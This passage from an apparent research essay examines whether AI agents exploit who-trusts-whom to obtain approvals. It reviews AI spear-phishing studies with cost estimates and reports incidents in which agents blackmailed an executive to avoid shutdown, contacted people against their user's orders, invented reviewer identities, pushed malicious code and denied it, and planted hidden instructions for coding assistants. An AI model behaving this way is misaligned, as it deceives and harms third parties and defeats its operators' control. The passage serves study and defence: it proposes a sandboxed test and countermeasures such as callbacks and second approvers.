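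Sending a request by email could also make it seem suspicious. Of 62 remarks about the choice of channel, 58 were negative, often because participants would have expected a call or a message on the office chat. About three-quarters of the remarks on the requested action were also negative, especially when an email asked for passwords or sensitive documents. An agent could know who trusts whom without knowing how those people normally make requests.

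More detail also made people less willing to report the emails, with reports falling from about 25% of all responses at the lowest level of detail to 16% at the highest. If people behaved as they said they would, an agent that wrote to them one at a time would see its chance of succeeding before the first report rise from 56% to 73%. Real reporting rates are usually far lower than those in the study, where participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing and had no option to ignore them.

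In a thesis, Maroni (2026) tested personalised emails on technically aware people and also found that personalisation increased clicks. The emails needed a correct name to be credible, and a relevant topic had a decisive effect on whether people engaged. Neither requires knowledge of a person's relationships.

Social media can easily supply such details. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh had five language models write 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They estimate that 10 to 15 posts per person provide most of the useful information. Relationships were one of five kinds of context, along with location, interests, mood and events. The published comparisons do not separate the five, so they cannot show whether mentioning a friend's name worked better than mentioning a hobby.

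Seventy people then rated some of the emails for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' emails averaged 2.75, while real phishing emails averaged 4.44. The group that rated the models' emails found ordinary office emails slightly more suspicious, with an average of 3.11.

The raters were not the people whose posts the models had used. The emails typically contained only one or two facts from a person's posts, alongside many names and other specifics that the models had made up. Unlike a stranger, the person concerned could often tell which details were invented, and this is what made Francia and colleagues' participants suspicious.

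### What a message costs and earns

Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write an email by hand. Their automated tool did the same work for about four cents. In the German trial, researching and writing an email took about 45 seconds of computing time and cost around three cents, or about 30 cents per click. The researcher who wrote by hand spent about half an hour per click.

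To estimate when automation pays, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful attack earns 136 dollars and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. With a click rate of 53.8%, an email then brings in

0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.72.

Sending each email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of labour at average Russian wages. That leaves 1.58 dollars per email towards building the tool, which would cost an estimated 16,120 dollars, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. An attacker would break even after about 10,200 emails. That number would fall to 2,859 if 7.9% of clicks paid off and rise to 54,123 if only 0.6% did.

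The result depends heavily on the click rate. At the German trial's click rate of 10.4%, an email would bring in about 33 cents, and breaking even would take roughly 84,000 emails. But current AI coding agents would probably build such a tool in far less than 260 hours. The weakest assumption is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. Heiding and colleagues took it from ordinary online marketing, where the people who click are shoppers rather than fraud victims. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge makes their profit estimates too high.

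These estimates concern small thefts from many people. An agent trying to get Ruth to approve a single payment of 40,000 euros could spend a thousand times as much on research, and the cost would still be small compared with the payment.

### Models that detect phishing

Language models can also help recipients spot phishing. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It recognised 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. It did worst on ordinary phishing from online collections, catching 81%, but caught all nine phishing emails written by human experts. Models generally did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was.

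Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with no false alarms in 18 emails, the true rate could be as high as 15%. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, even a 1% rate would be a nuisance, because staff would see about ten false alarms for every real attack.

Claude often based its suspicion on the sender's address and other details about the sender. Those details don't help when a criminal writes from a colleague's hijacked account. The detectors in the Enron simulation also did worse when the attacker could use real correspondence.

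Conventional filters may offer little protection against personal emails. The German university's commercial security systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails from the trial. Czybik and colleagues note that they used the same invented senders repeatedly, so a filter could have caught many more emails once it knew the senders' names.

A developer can also try to stop the message before a model writes it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* tested three ready-made safety filters on 1,750 requests for phishing emails. In their standard form, the filters flagged 0%, 12.1% and 19.2% of the requests. When the researchers gave the filters a description of what such requests contain, the rates rose to between 84.3% and 96.0%. A filter helps only if the request passes through it. The models in the German trial ran on private computers, where a criminal could leave the filter out.

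### Changing opinions and getting compliance

The content of a message may matter much more than knowledge of its reader. If so, an agent would gain little from working out whom Ruth trusts and would do better to write a good argument.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment on political persuasion, which seems to support this view. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training models specifically to persuade raised their effect on people's opinions by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended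 to make their claims less accurate.

Salvi and colleagues got a different result the same year in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had about 81% higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement than a human opponent without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human. This suggests that personal information can help, but Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment was far larger, so its result is the better guide to the average effect on political opinions.

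Some phishing evidence also favours content. In the German trial, a skilled writer given the same kind of information as the models got more than twice as many clicks, and longer profiles did not help the models.

But getting someone to comply with a request is different from changing their opinion. Ruth already believes that her company should pay its debts, so she only has to decide whether this invoice is genuine and whether the sender is entitled to ask for payment. Bakker's support is evidence on both points, but the kind of personal information that the persuasion experiments supplied, such as age and political affiliation, is not.

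The measurements also differ. A shift of a few points in people's opinions may not lead any of them to act. The Indiana experiment measured what students did, and they were far more likely to hand over a password when the same message seemed to come from a friend.

The political experiments therefore do not show that knowing a person's relationships is useless for getting compliance. They did not test it.

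The political results apply more directly when an agent seeks a real endorsement. To win Bakker's support, the agent has to convince him that the invoice is in order, and a long, well-informed argument might do that better than using what it knows about his friends. If Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about accuracy also holds for invoices, the most persuasive argument could contain more false claims than less persuasive ones.

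### A scam in a known author's name

A case from October 2026 shows how a scammer can combine a trusted name with a long conversation. In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (2026), Russ Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, describes an email that praised a book he had written. The sender claimed to be David Epstein, a best-selling nonfiction author. Poldrack found the greeting slightly odd, but he answered the same evening in case the email was real.

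The exchange continued the next day. Poldrack enjoyed it at first but increasingly suspected that a language model was writing the replies. After the third message, he contacted Epstein's office, which confirmed that the emails were not from Epstein and said that many other authors had received similar ones.

He also asked Claude to examine the conversation, and it pointed out that the first email read like the description on the book's cover, that every reply followed the same plan, and that the replies contained nothing that only Epstein could have written. The questions also became a little more personal each time. Claude thought it equally possible that a model was acting alone or that a person was using one to write everything. Replies took between 40 minutes and more than eight hours, which could mean that a person was involved or that the scammer had built in delays.

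On 8 October, two days after the first email, Poldrack still did not know what the sender wanted, so he asked. Starting a scam with two days of friendly conversation about statistics would take a human a lot of effort, but a model very little.

The scam used Epstein's reputation, but there is no sign that it used a relationship graph. The recipients seem to have had little in common except having written books, which anyone can learn from a publisher's website. Poldrack did not need a personal connection to Epstein for the name to get his attention. A relationship graph would have mattered more if the scammer had picked an author Poldrack knew well, but then Poldrack would also have been more likely to notice that the replies sounded wrong.

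In another scam aimed at writers, the scammer invented the relationships. Strauss (2026), in *The Editor Impersonation Scam*, describes a scheme, driven by generative AI, that impersonated editors at major publishers. The supposed editor referred the writer to a literary agent, who recommended someone selling editing services. The same scammer played all three people. A writer who believed the editor was real had a reason to trust the agent, and then the seller. The scammer did not have to find out whom the writer trusted or persuade anyone to give a referral. But the scheme depended on the writer believing in the editor, whose identity the writer could check by contacting the publisher directly.

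## Whether agents seek out people, and how they have chosen them

In the phishing trials and the author scams, a person had already decided that somebody should receive a message. An agent that works out whom Ruth trusts must first decide that it needs Ruth. Several agents made that kind of decision in 2026, some in tests and some on the open internet. They picked people for their job, their fame, their interests or their power over a decision. None of the agents described here picked someone because that person trusted a third person whose name the agent could use.

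### Tests in which researchers supplied the people

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early case. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether an early version of GPT-4 could acquire resources. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped.

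The model made up the lie itself, but a researcher had given it the idea of hiring someone by pointing it to TaskRabbit, and carried out its instructions in the browser. The worker did small jobs for money, and the model knew nothing about the worker's relationships.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind paid people to chat with Gemini 1.0 models that had hidden aims, such as getting the participant to click a suspicious link. The models did not choose whom they talked to, so a test like this measures how well a model can influence someone who is already talking to it, but cannot show whether the model would seek people out.

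Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) came closer to relationship graphs, because the models could read email. In its best-known scenario, a model managing an invented company's inbox learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the 16 models tested threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version. Nobody had suggested blackmail, but the researchers had placed the two facts close together and left the models few other ways to keep running.

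The models chose the executive for his power over the shutdown, and they used what they had read about his relationships to threaten him. Trust transfer uses relationships in the opposite way. An agent that mentions Bakker to Ruth relies on her good opinion of him, while a blackmailer relies on the victim's fear of what other people will think. Blackmail would work on Owen as well as on Ruth if the agent found something he wanted to hide, even if he checked invoices carefully.

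A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models in other invented situations. In one, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who was closing his startup and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. At his request, the model sent the investors a notice with a misleading figure. In one run, it then found stronger evidence of fraud and told the lawyer handling the closure without asking Marcus. He told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned investors while he was away.

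GPT-5.5 picked the lawyer for her role and the investors because the money was theirs. An agent that chose people based on who trusts whom might have asked the lawyer to warn the investors, who had more reason to believe her than a message from Marcus's laptop. Lynch and colleagues were searching for striking failures, so this run shows that a model can contact people against its user's wishes, but not how often one would.

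### Pressure on software maintainers

Anyone can propose changes to an open-source software project, but its maintainers decide whether to accept them. An agent with code to contribute therefore needs a person's approval, like the agent in the invoice case.

Lynch and colleagues describe how an agent known as MJ Rathbun reacted when a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. It published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him reverse the decision. It targeted him because he had rejected its code, and it tried to damage his reputation with other people instead of using the influence of someone he respected.

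A more elaborate case followed in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 actions on the real internet that were outside the test's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

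Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so counting runs gives a better idea of how common the behaviour was. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that in the most serious run, which lasted about 34 hours, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got some of its software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched there for a related project. It found one whose name happened to contain a word from the test. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post, adds that activity around this project led the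 agent to another developer, whose public email address shared a term with the test network's records. Neither developer had anything to do with the test.

The agent researched the project's maintainers and proposed a change that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code. It then created a second identity to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code, and wrote to both developers under invented names. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistants that might read the project's pages.

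Another GitHub user became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this and had its invented reviewer back up the denial. It planned to post the reviewer's comment a few minutes after its own so that the two would not look coordinated, according to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Later the agent called the malicious code an honest mistake, pretended to have removed it and tried to add it again. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

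### What the agent looked for in a person

Mythos 5 sought approval from the maintainers because only they could give it. It used a connection between people when it moved from the first developer to the second, but only to find another target. There is no sign that it tried to work out whom either developer trusted.

Both the endorsement and the reviewer who gave it were made up. No maintainer had any history with this reviewer, who could add only the appearance of a second opinion. An agent with a relationship graph might have claimed the support of a programmer whose work the maintainer usually accepted. That would probably have been more persuasive, but it would also have been easier to disprove, because the maintainer could have asked the programmer.

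The agent's first mistake was choosing the wrong people. Their project had no connection with the test network, so approval would not have given the agent the data it was looking for. Of the five steps from data to action, it went wrong at inference, then spent more than a day on the later steps. Such mistakes can still hurt the people an agent picks. According to Chaos Labs, earlier versions of the malicious code could have compromised developers or users if the maintainer had accepted them, although the final version would not have worked outside the test network.

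### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity and deliberately given the agents internet access, so Mythos 5 could reach the maintainers without breaking out of anything. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a configuration error also put the intended solution off limits, which made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with this error. But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

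Some experts think these conditions largely explain the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that an AI system will hack if people ask it to, and that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind it. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier classes the incident as "genie behavior", after spirits that grant wishes in ways nobody intended. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt.

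Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried. He told Scientific American that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He thinks this behaviour may be hard to remove, and may not be a quirk of one company's training, because it has happened with models from several developers.

Mitchell's explanation fits the hacking better than the deception. AISI had asked the agent to hack, but nobody had asked it to persuade anyone or invent a reviewer. The open internet let the agent reach the maintainers, but the agent itself thought of winning them over. Hobbhahn is therefore right to take its choice of route seriously. Still, one long run under unusual conditions is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do something similar, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate this.

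AISI announced in August that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, would review the incident. AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR by October, but the review does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a different incident, in which OpenAI agents worked together through an unauthorised message board and coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

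### Whether the agent thought the maintainers were real

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". If it really believed they were characters in the exercise, it made a factual mistake and may not have been willing to deceive real people. Its recorded reasoning is mixed evidence about what it believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent thought GitHub was likely "genuinely real" but apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the test.

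In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in a simulation without internet access. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model carry on, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

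With about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 insertions, it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. An instruction in a summary may also influence an agent less than one from its operator, so these rates may not apply when the operator has clearly forbidden an action.

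The model often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use them too. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. If the model had merely been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported that conclusion too. The researchers suggest the cause was "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue.

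Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. The share of attack runs that included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 11% to 57% across models.

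These results mean that an agent's statements are a poor guide to how it will treat people. When asked, an agent might say it would be wrong to claim Bakker's support without asking him, then claim it anyway while struggling to find someone to approve the invoice.

Only the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in this experiment. It also showed more awareness that it might be in a test, which generally led models not to attack. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement in newer models, while AISI cannot rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

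### Agents that email strangers

Outside tests, agents have mostly written to people who are easy to find. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published two emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous agents. The first said it had 24 hours to increase a digital wallet's balance from $4.75 to $10, and that it was not allowed to use its operator's identity or to claim to be human if sincerely asked. It also said it had kept a record of the obstacles it met online, which it thought would interest Schneier. The second sent him a survey of traps for AI in website sign-up forms and hoped he would link to it.

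Schneier suspects that he appears in the models' training data as someone to write to about security problems, as many people already do. If so, the agents chose him because he is well known and works on security. The sender of the first email asked for nothing and said the findings were free, so it is unclear how the email would have helped it reach 10 dollars. Schneier does not describe checking whether the senders were agents acting alone, and a person could have chosen him or written the emails.

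Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* reports several cases in which agents also wrote to consciousness researchers about the agents' own possible consciousness. The agents apparently wrote to them because of their research. An agent could find these researchers from a public list of papers, without knowing who worked with whom.

Agents on a platform called iLands have written to journalists and publications, often to earn money. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) counted more than a dozen such emails to the technology site Futurism in six weeks, many from agents offering to write articles for a fee. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes how one writer received half a dozen offers of research help in two days. In *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, Codega (2026) describes an email from an agent that wanted to advertise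 a short adventure for the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. The agent seems to have matched the recipient to its product, since it wrote to Rascal, a publication about such games.

The platform gave these agents a reason to look for money. Smith (2026), the writer behind Tedium, posted a statement by Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands. Agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and a thousand tokens cost about a dollar in computing. They spend about 230 tokens a day on average, so the starting balance lasts roughly two to six weeks. After that, an agent has to earn more or enter a state called "Deep Rest". Tang mentions publishing creations, building services and taking on tasks as ways to earn a living, but not emailing strangers, which may have been the agents' own idea.

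One agent, Yun, told Futurism that it had been trying to earn its first 20 dollars and called looking for work a "survival mechanic". Twenty dollars would keep it running for almost three months at the average rate of spending. But Yun's situation was less desperate than it seemed from the email, because only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest, which Tang says is reversible. Yun's profile picture also appealed to pity by resembling a child.

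Yun did select recipients in a simple way. It wrote that it had not approached one outlet because the outlet had a policy against AI-written submissions. This resembles the decision to write to Ruth and not to Owen, since in both cases the agent avoids someone likely to refuse, but Yun only had to read a policy on a website.

The number of emails also suggests that the platform's agents did not choose recipients very carefully. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes the result as spam. But thousands of agents might each write to a few suitable journalists and still fill the same inboxes, because each would find the same public addresses.

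### The grounds for choosing people

| Case | Who set the goal | Whose idea was it to contact people? | Why these people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and TaskRabbit, 2023 | Researchers | A researcher's | Available for paid work |
| Google DeepMind's tests, 2024 | Researchers | The researchers' | Paid participants |
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Researchers, who also created the threat of a shutdown | The model's | Power over the shutdown |
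| GPT-5.5 and Marcus, 2026 | Marcus, until the model acted against him | Marcus's for the first notice, then the model's | Lawyer's role, investors' stake |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Unclear | The agent's, for the public attack | Had rejected its code |
| AISI incident, 2026 | AISI | The agent's | Authority to approve code |
| Emails to Schneier, 2026 | An operator in one case, unclear in the other | Apparently the agents' | Fame and expertise |
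| Emails to consciousness researchers, 2026 | Unclear | Apparently the agents' | Research subject |
| iLands emails, 2026 | The platform, by making agents pay their way | Apparently the agents' | Occupation and subject |

The agents made most of these choices based on role and subject. Both are easy to look up, and they are usually a better guide than relationships to who is able to help. A maintainer can accept code whether or not anyone trusts him. Relationships become useful when several people, like Ruth and Owen, could grant the same request and some are easier to persuade than others. Few of these agents faced that situation, and most had no correspondence they could have used to decide whom to prefer.

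The closest example of choosing people by their relationships is the Enron phishing simulation, but the attacking model did not come up with that strategy itself.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that agents don't do this. Journalists wrote about iLands because its agents contacted so many people and said openly that they were AI. AISI noticed its incident because of unusual network traffic, not because the agent had chosen a particular maintainer. If an office assistant wrote to Ruth because she defers to Bakker, the email would look ordinary, and probably nobody would ask why it went to her.

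### A safe way to test it

Researchers could find out whether agents choose people in this way without involving real people. They would invent a company, decide who in it trusts whom, and write a year of email between its employees. In a real company, they would have to guess who trusts whom.

The agent's task would be to get an invoice approved. Its instructions would not mention Bakker, persuasion or whom to approach. Four employees would have equal authority to approve the invoice, and each would stand out in one way:

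- Owen is the official contact for invoices.
- Sanne is well known and often speaks at conferences.
- Milan answers most messages within minutes.
- Ruth rarely questions anything from Bakker.

The recipient of the agent's first email would then suggest whether it had chosen by role, fame, availability or relationship. The researchers would swap these traits among the four names between runs, in case a model prefers one of the names or writes to whoever is listed first.

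A control condition would use the same company without the relationship data. The researchers would replace every message that showed how the four respond to Bakker with one of similar length on another subject. Everything else, including Milan's quick replies, would stay the same. If an agent picked Ruth for some other reason that nobody had thought of, it would pick her about equally often in both conditions. Only a difference in how often it picked her would show that the relationship data had affected its choice.

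Suppose the agent writes to Ruth first in 10% of control runs and in 30% of runs with relationship data. Researchers would need about 62 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. With 20 runs in each, the number Lynch and colleagues used per model, the chance would be about one in three.

The AISI incident suggests another comparison, in which the official way of submitting an invoice works in half of the runs and stalls in the other half. Agents may be more willing to look for a compliant person when the official way seems closed. Testing both versions with and without relationship data would take about 250 runs per model.

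The researchers could also test whether the agent's email passes on a real endorsement from Bakker or invents one, as Mythos 5 did. In some runs, Bakker's earlier messages would show that he supports the payment, and in others he would never have mentioned it. The researchers should record separately any run in which the agent first asks Bakker for his support.

Another model could play the employees, or the researchers could write the employees' replies in advance. Simulated employees are a poor guide to how often real people would comply, but this matters less here because the main result is whom the agent approaches. If the prepared replies have Owen always refuse, the researchers can also see whether the agent then turns to Ruth, asks its operator for help or gives up.

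The agent should have no internet connection or working email account, so that it cannot reach a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues used a simulator of this kind, in which nothing the models did affected the outside world.

A harder problem is that the model may realise it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their experiment on the maintainers because it too often recognised the simulation. Researchers should therefore record any sign of this in the model's reasoning. If a model suspects a test and does not exploit Ruth's trust in Bakker, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may be behaving well only for the testers. Järviniemi and colleagues would still treat exploitation by such a model as important evidence, since models sometimes mistake real situations for simulations.

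The researchers could also ask separate copies of the model whether it would be acceptable to choose Ruth because she does not check. Comparing their answers with what the agent did would show whether the gap found in the maintainer experiment also appears in ordinary office work.

A company invented for a test would contain clearer clues than a real inbox, so a positive result would show that an agent is inclined to use relationships but wouldn't show that it can infer them reliably. Later versions of the test could make the clues fainter, such as by having Ruth sometimes question Bakker or by giving her so few messages from him that her record could be due to chance. The researchers could then see how much evidence an agent needs before it acts on a guess about whom someone trusts.

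## What stops it: checks by recipients, organisations and agent developers

Most checks that would stop an agent from exploiting Ruth's trust in Bakker also stop ordinary fraud, so defenders can use them without knowing why the agent picked her. In a fraud called business email compromise, criminals already pose as people their victims know and ask for payments. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts the 2025 losses at 3 billion dollars.

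Defenders can interrupt each of the five steps from data to action, though not equally well.

| Step | What can interrupt it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Get data about people | Less public detail, narrower access to inboxes | Organisations, operators |
| Infer ties and trust | Data protection law, alerts about unusual searches | Regulators, organisations |
| Select recipients | Logs of whom the agent chose and what it had read | Operators |
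| Make contact | Email detection, warnings, human approval before sending | Organisations, operators |
| Obtain the action | A call to the trusted person, a second approver, a check of the invoice itself | Recipients, organisations |

Outsiders cannot see an agent infer relationships or choose a recipient, so most defences either limit the data it starts with or act on the message it sends.

### Calling the trusted person

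When a request mentions Bakker, Ruth can phone him before she acts. Security specialists call this out-of-band verification: confirming a request through a different channel from the one it came by. If the agent has impersonated Bakker or invented his endorsement, he will say so. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) points out that an impostor who can fake an executive's voice on a call would find it much harder to intercept the executive's own phone as well. Writing a more persuasive message does not help the agent pass this check, because Ruth is confirming the claim with Bakker himself.

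In its guidelines on callbacks, the bank J.P. Morgan tells companies to confirm payment instructions by calling the vendor themselves, using contact details they already have. It warns them never to ask the vendor to phone in, because a criminal who had taken over the vendor's email would see the request and make the call.

A familiar voice is weak evidence too. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites an experiment with cloned voices of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in about 80% of trials, and they identified recordings as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. If someone who sounds like Bakker phones Ruth, she should hang up and call the number she already has for Bakker.

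If the agent has misled Bakker, he will sincerely confirm his support, so Ruth needs evidence that doesn't come from him, such as the original order and a record that the goods arrived.

A call takes two people a few minutes, which is reasonable for a payment of 40,000 euros but too long for every routine request. A company could require calls for new bank details, unusually large sums and requests for access. Ruth would then call even when she isn't suspicious, which is important because she rarely questions anything from Bakker. He would also have to welcome the calls, because many staff will skip the check if they expect a director to be annoyed.

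### Reports and warnings

If Ruth reports a suspicious request, she may protect Owen from the next one. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) tested reporting at a large company, where 14,733 employees each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Employees could report suspicious emails with a button in their email program, and reported about 9% of the simulated ones. Around 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. The workload was small because an automatic tool sorted the reports of real emails and left IT staff with about 1.5 a day to judge.

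The researchers estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, the first probably within five minutes. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared groups of employees at a financial technology company who received the same email. In 36–55% of these groups, somebody reported the email before anyone fell for it.

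This speed helps against a mass mailing. If the agent writes only to Ruth, nobody else can report the message, and if she reports it after paying, her report can protect only other people. A report is also much less likely when few people receive the message, as the earlier calculations showed.

Warnings had a larger effect than reporting or training. *Phishing in Organizations* divided the employees into three groups of about the same size. Those who saw no warning on the simulated emails clicked 3,964 times, those who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and those who saw a detailed one clicked 1,289 times. A warning cut clicks by about two-thirds, and the extra detail made no significant difference.

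But the company knew which emails were simulated, so it could put a warning on every one. In practice, a filter would have to flag the message as suspicious first, and the German university's filters missed almost every email in the trial. A label on all email from outside the company would avoid that problem, but people may stop noticing a label they see all day.

The company had also planned a simulated email made to look as if it came from its chief executive, but cancelled it because it confused staff. That email would have been the closest match to a request in Bakker's name.

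### What training adds

Many organisations send simulated phishing to their staff and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested such training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and sent them simulated phishing in eight monthly rounds. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. How recently people had completed the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

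Whether employees fell for a phishing email depended far more on the email than on their training. Among untrained employees, fewer than 2% fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about holiday policy. Training had little effect partly because more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

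In *Phishing in Organizations*, training seems to have backfired. The company showed half of the employees a voluntary training page whenever they failed a phishing test. That half entered passwords or enabled malicious attachments 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other half. These totals include first failures, which happened before anyone had seen the page, but more people in the training half also clicked on two or more emails (801, compared with 647). In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack.

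Rozema and Davis found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 employees, whether it consisted of lectures alone or included exercises. But their untrained group had only 462 people, so they would probably have missed a benefit as small as 1.7 points. The click rate was again clearly higher for hard emails (15.0%) than for easy ones (7.0%).

The design of the training page may explain some of the disagreement. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page still seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This effect largely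 disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or explicitly urged people to report. Seventeen campaigns are not many for comparing page designs, and the university did not assign the designs at random.

Hydari and colleagues' data also show that a few people do much of the reporting. Employees who had reported one email reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the rest. An agent that could recognise the habitual reporters would leave them out.

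All four studies used emails written for a broad audience, so none shows whether training would help Ruth with a request that mentions Bakker. It may not, because training mostly teaches people to spot suspicious messages, and a well-chosen request to Ruth may contain nothing suspicious. A rule requiring her to call Bakker about large payments works even when she notices nothing wrong.

### A second approver

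*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) recommends that two people approve any transaction above a set amount, each verifying it through a separate channel. The benefit depends heavily on who the second person is. In the earlier example, Ruth approves 60% of requests of a certain kind and Owen approves 10%. If both have to approve and they decide independently, 6% get through. If Owen is replaced by someone who defers to Bakker as much as Ruth does, 36% get through, and this could rise to 60% if one approver follows the other.

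The company should therefore choose the second approver itself. If Ruth or the sender can choose, an agent with a relationship graph could look for the most compliant pair.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* argues that deceiving two people at once is costly for an attacker. That may be true of a human fraudster, but a second tailored email costs an agent only a few cents. The protection therefore has to come from differences between the approvers and between their checks. If the agent has misled Bakker and both Ruth and Owen phone him, they will get the same wrong answer. One of them should phone him while the other compares the invoice with the order.

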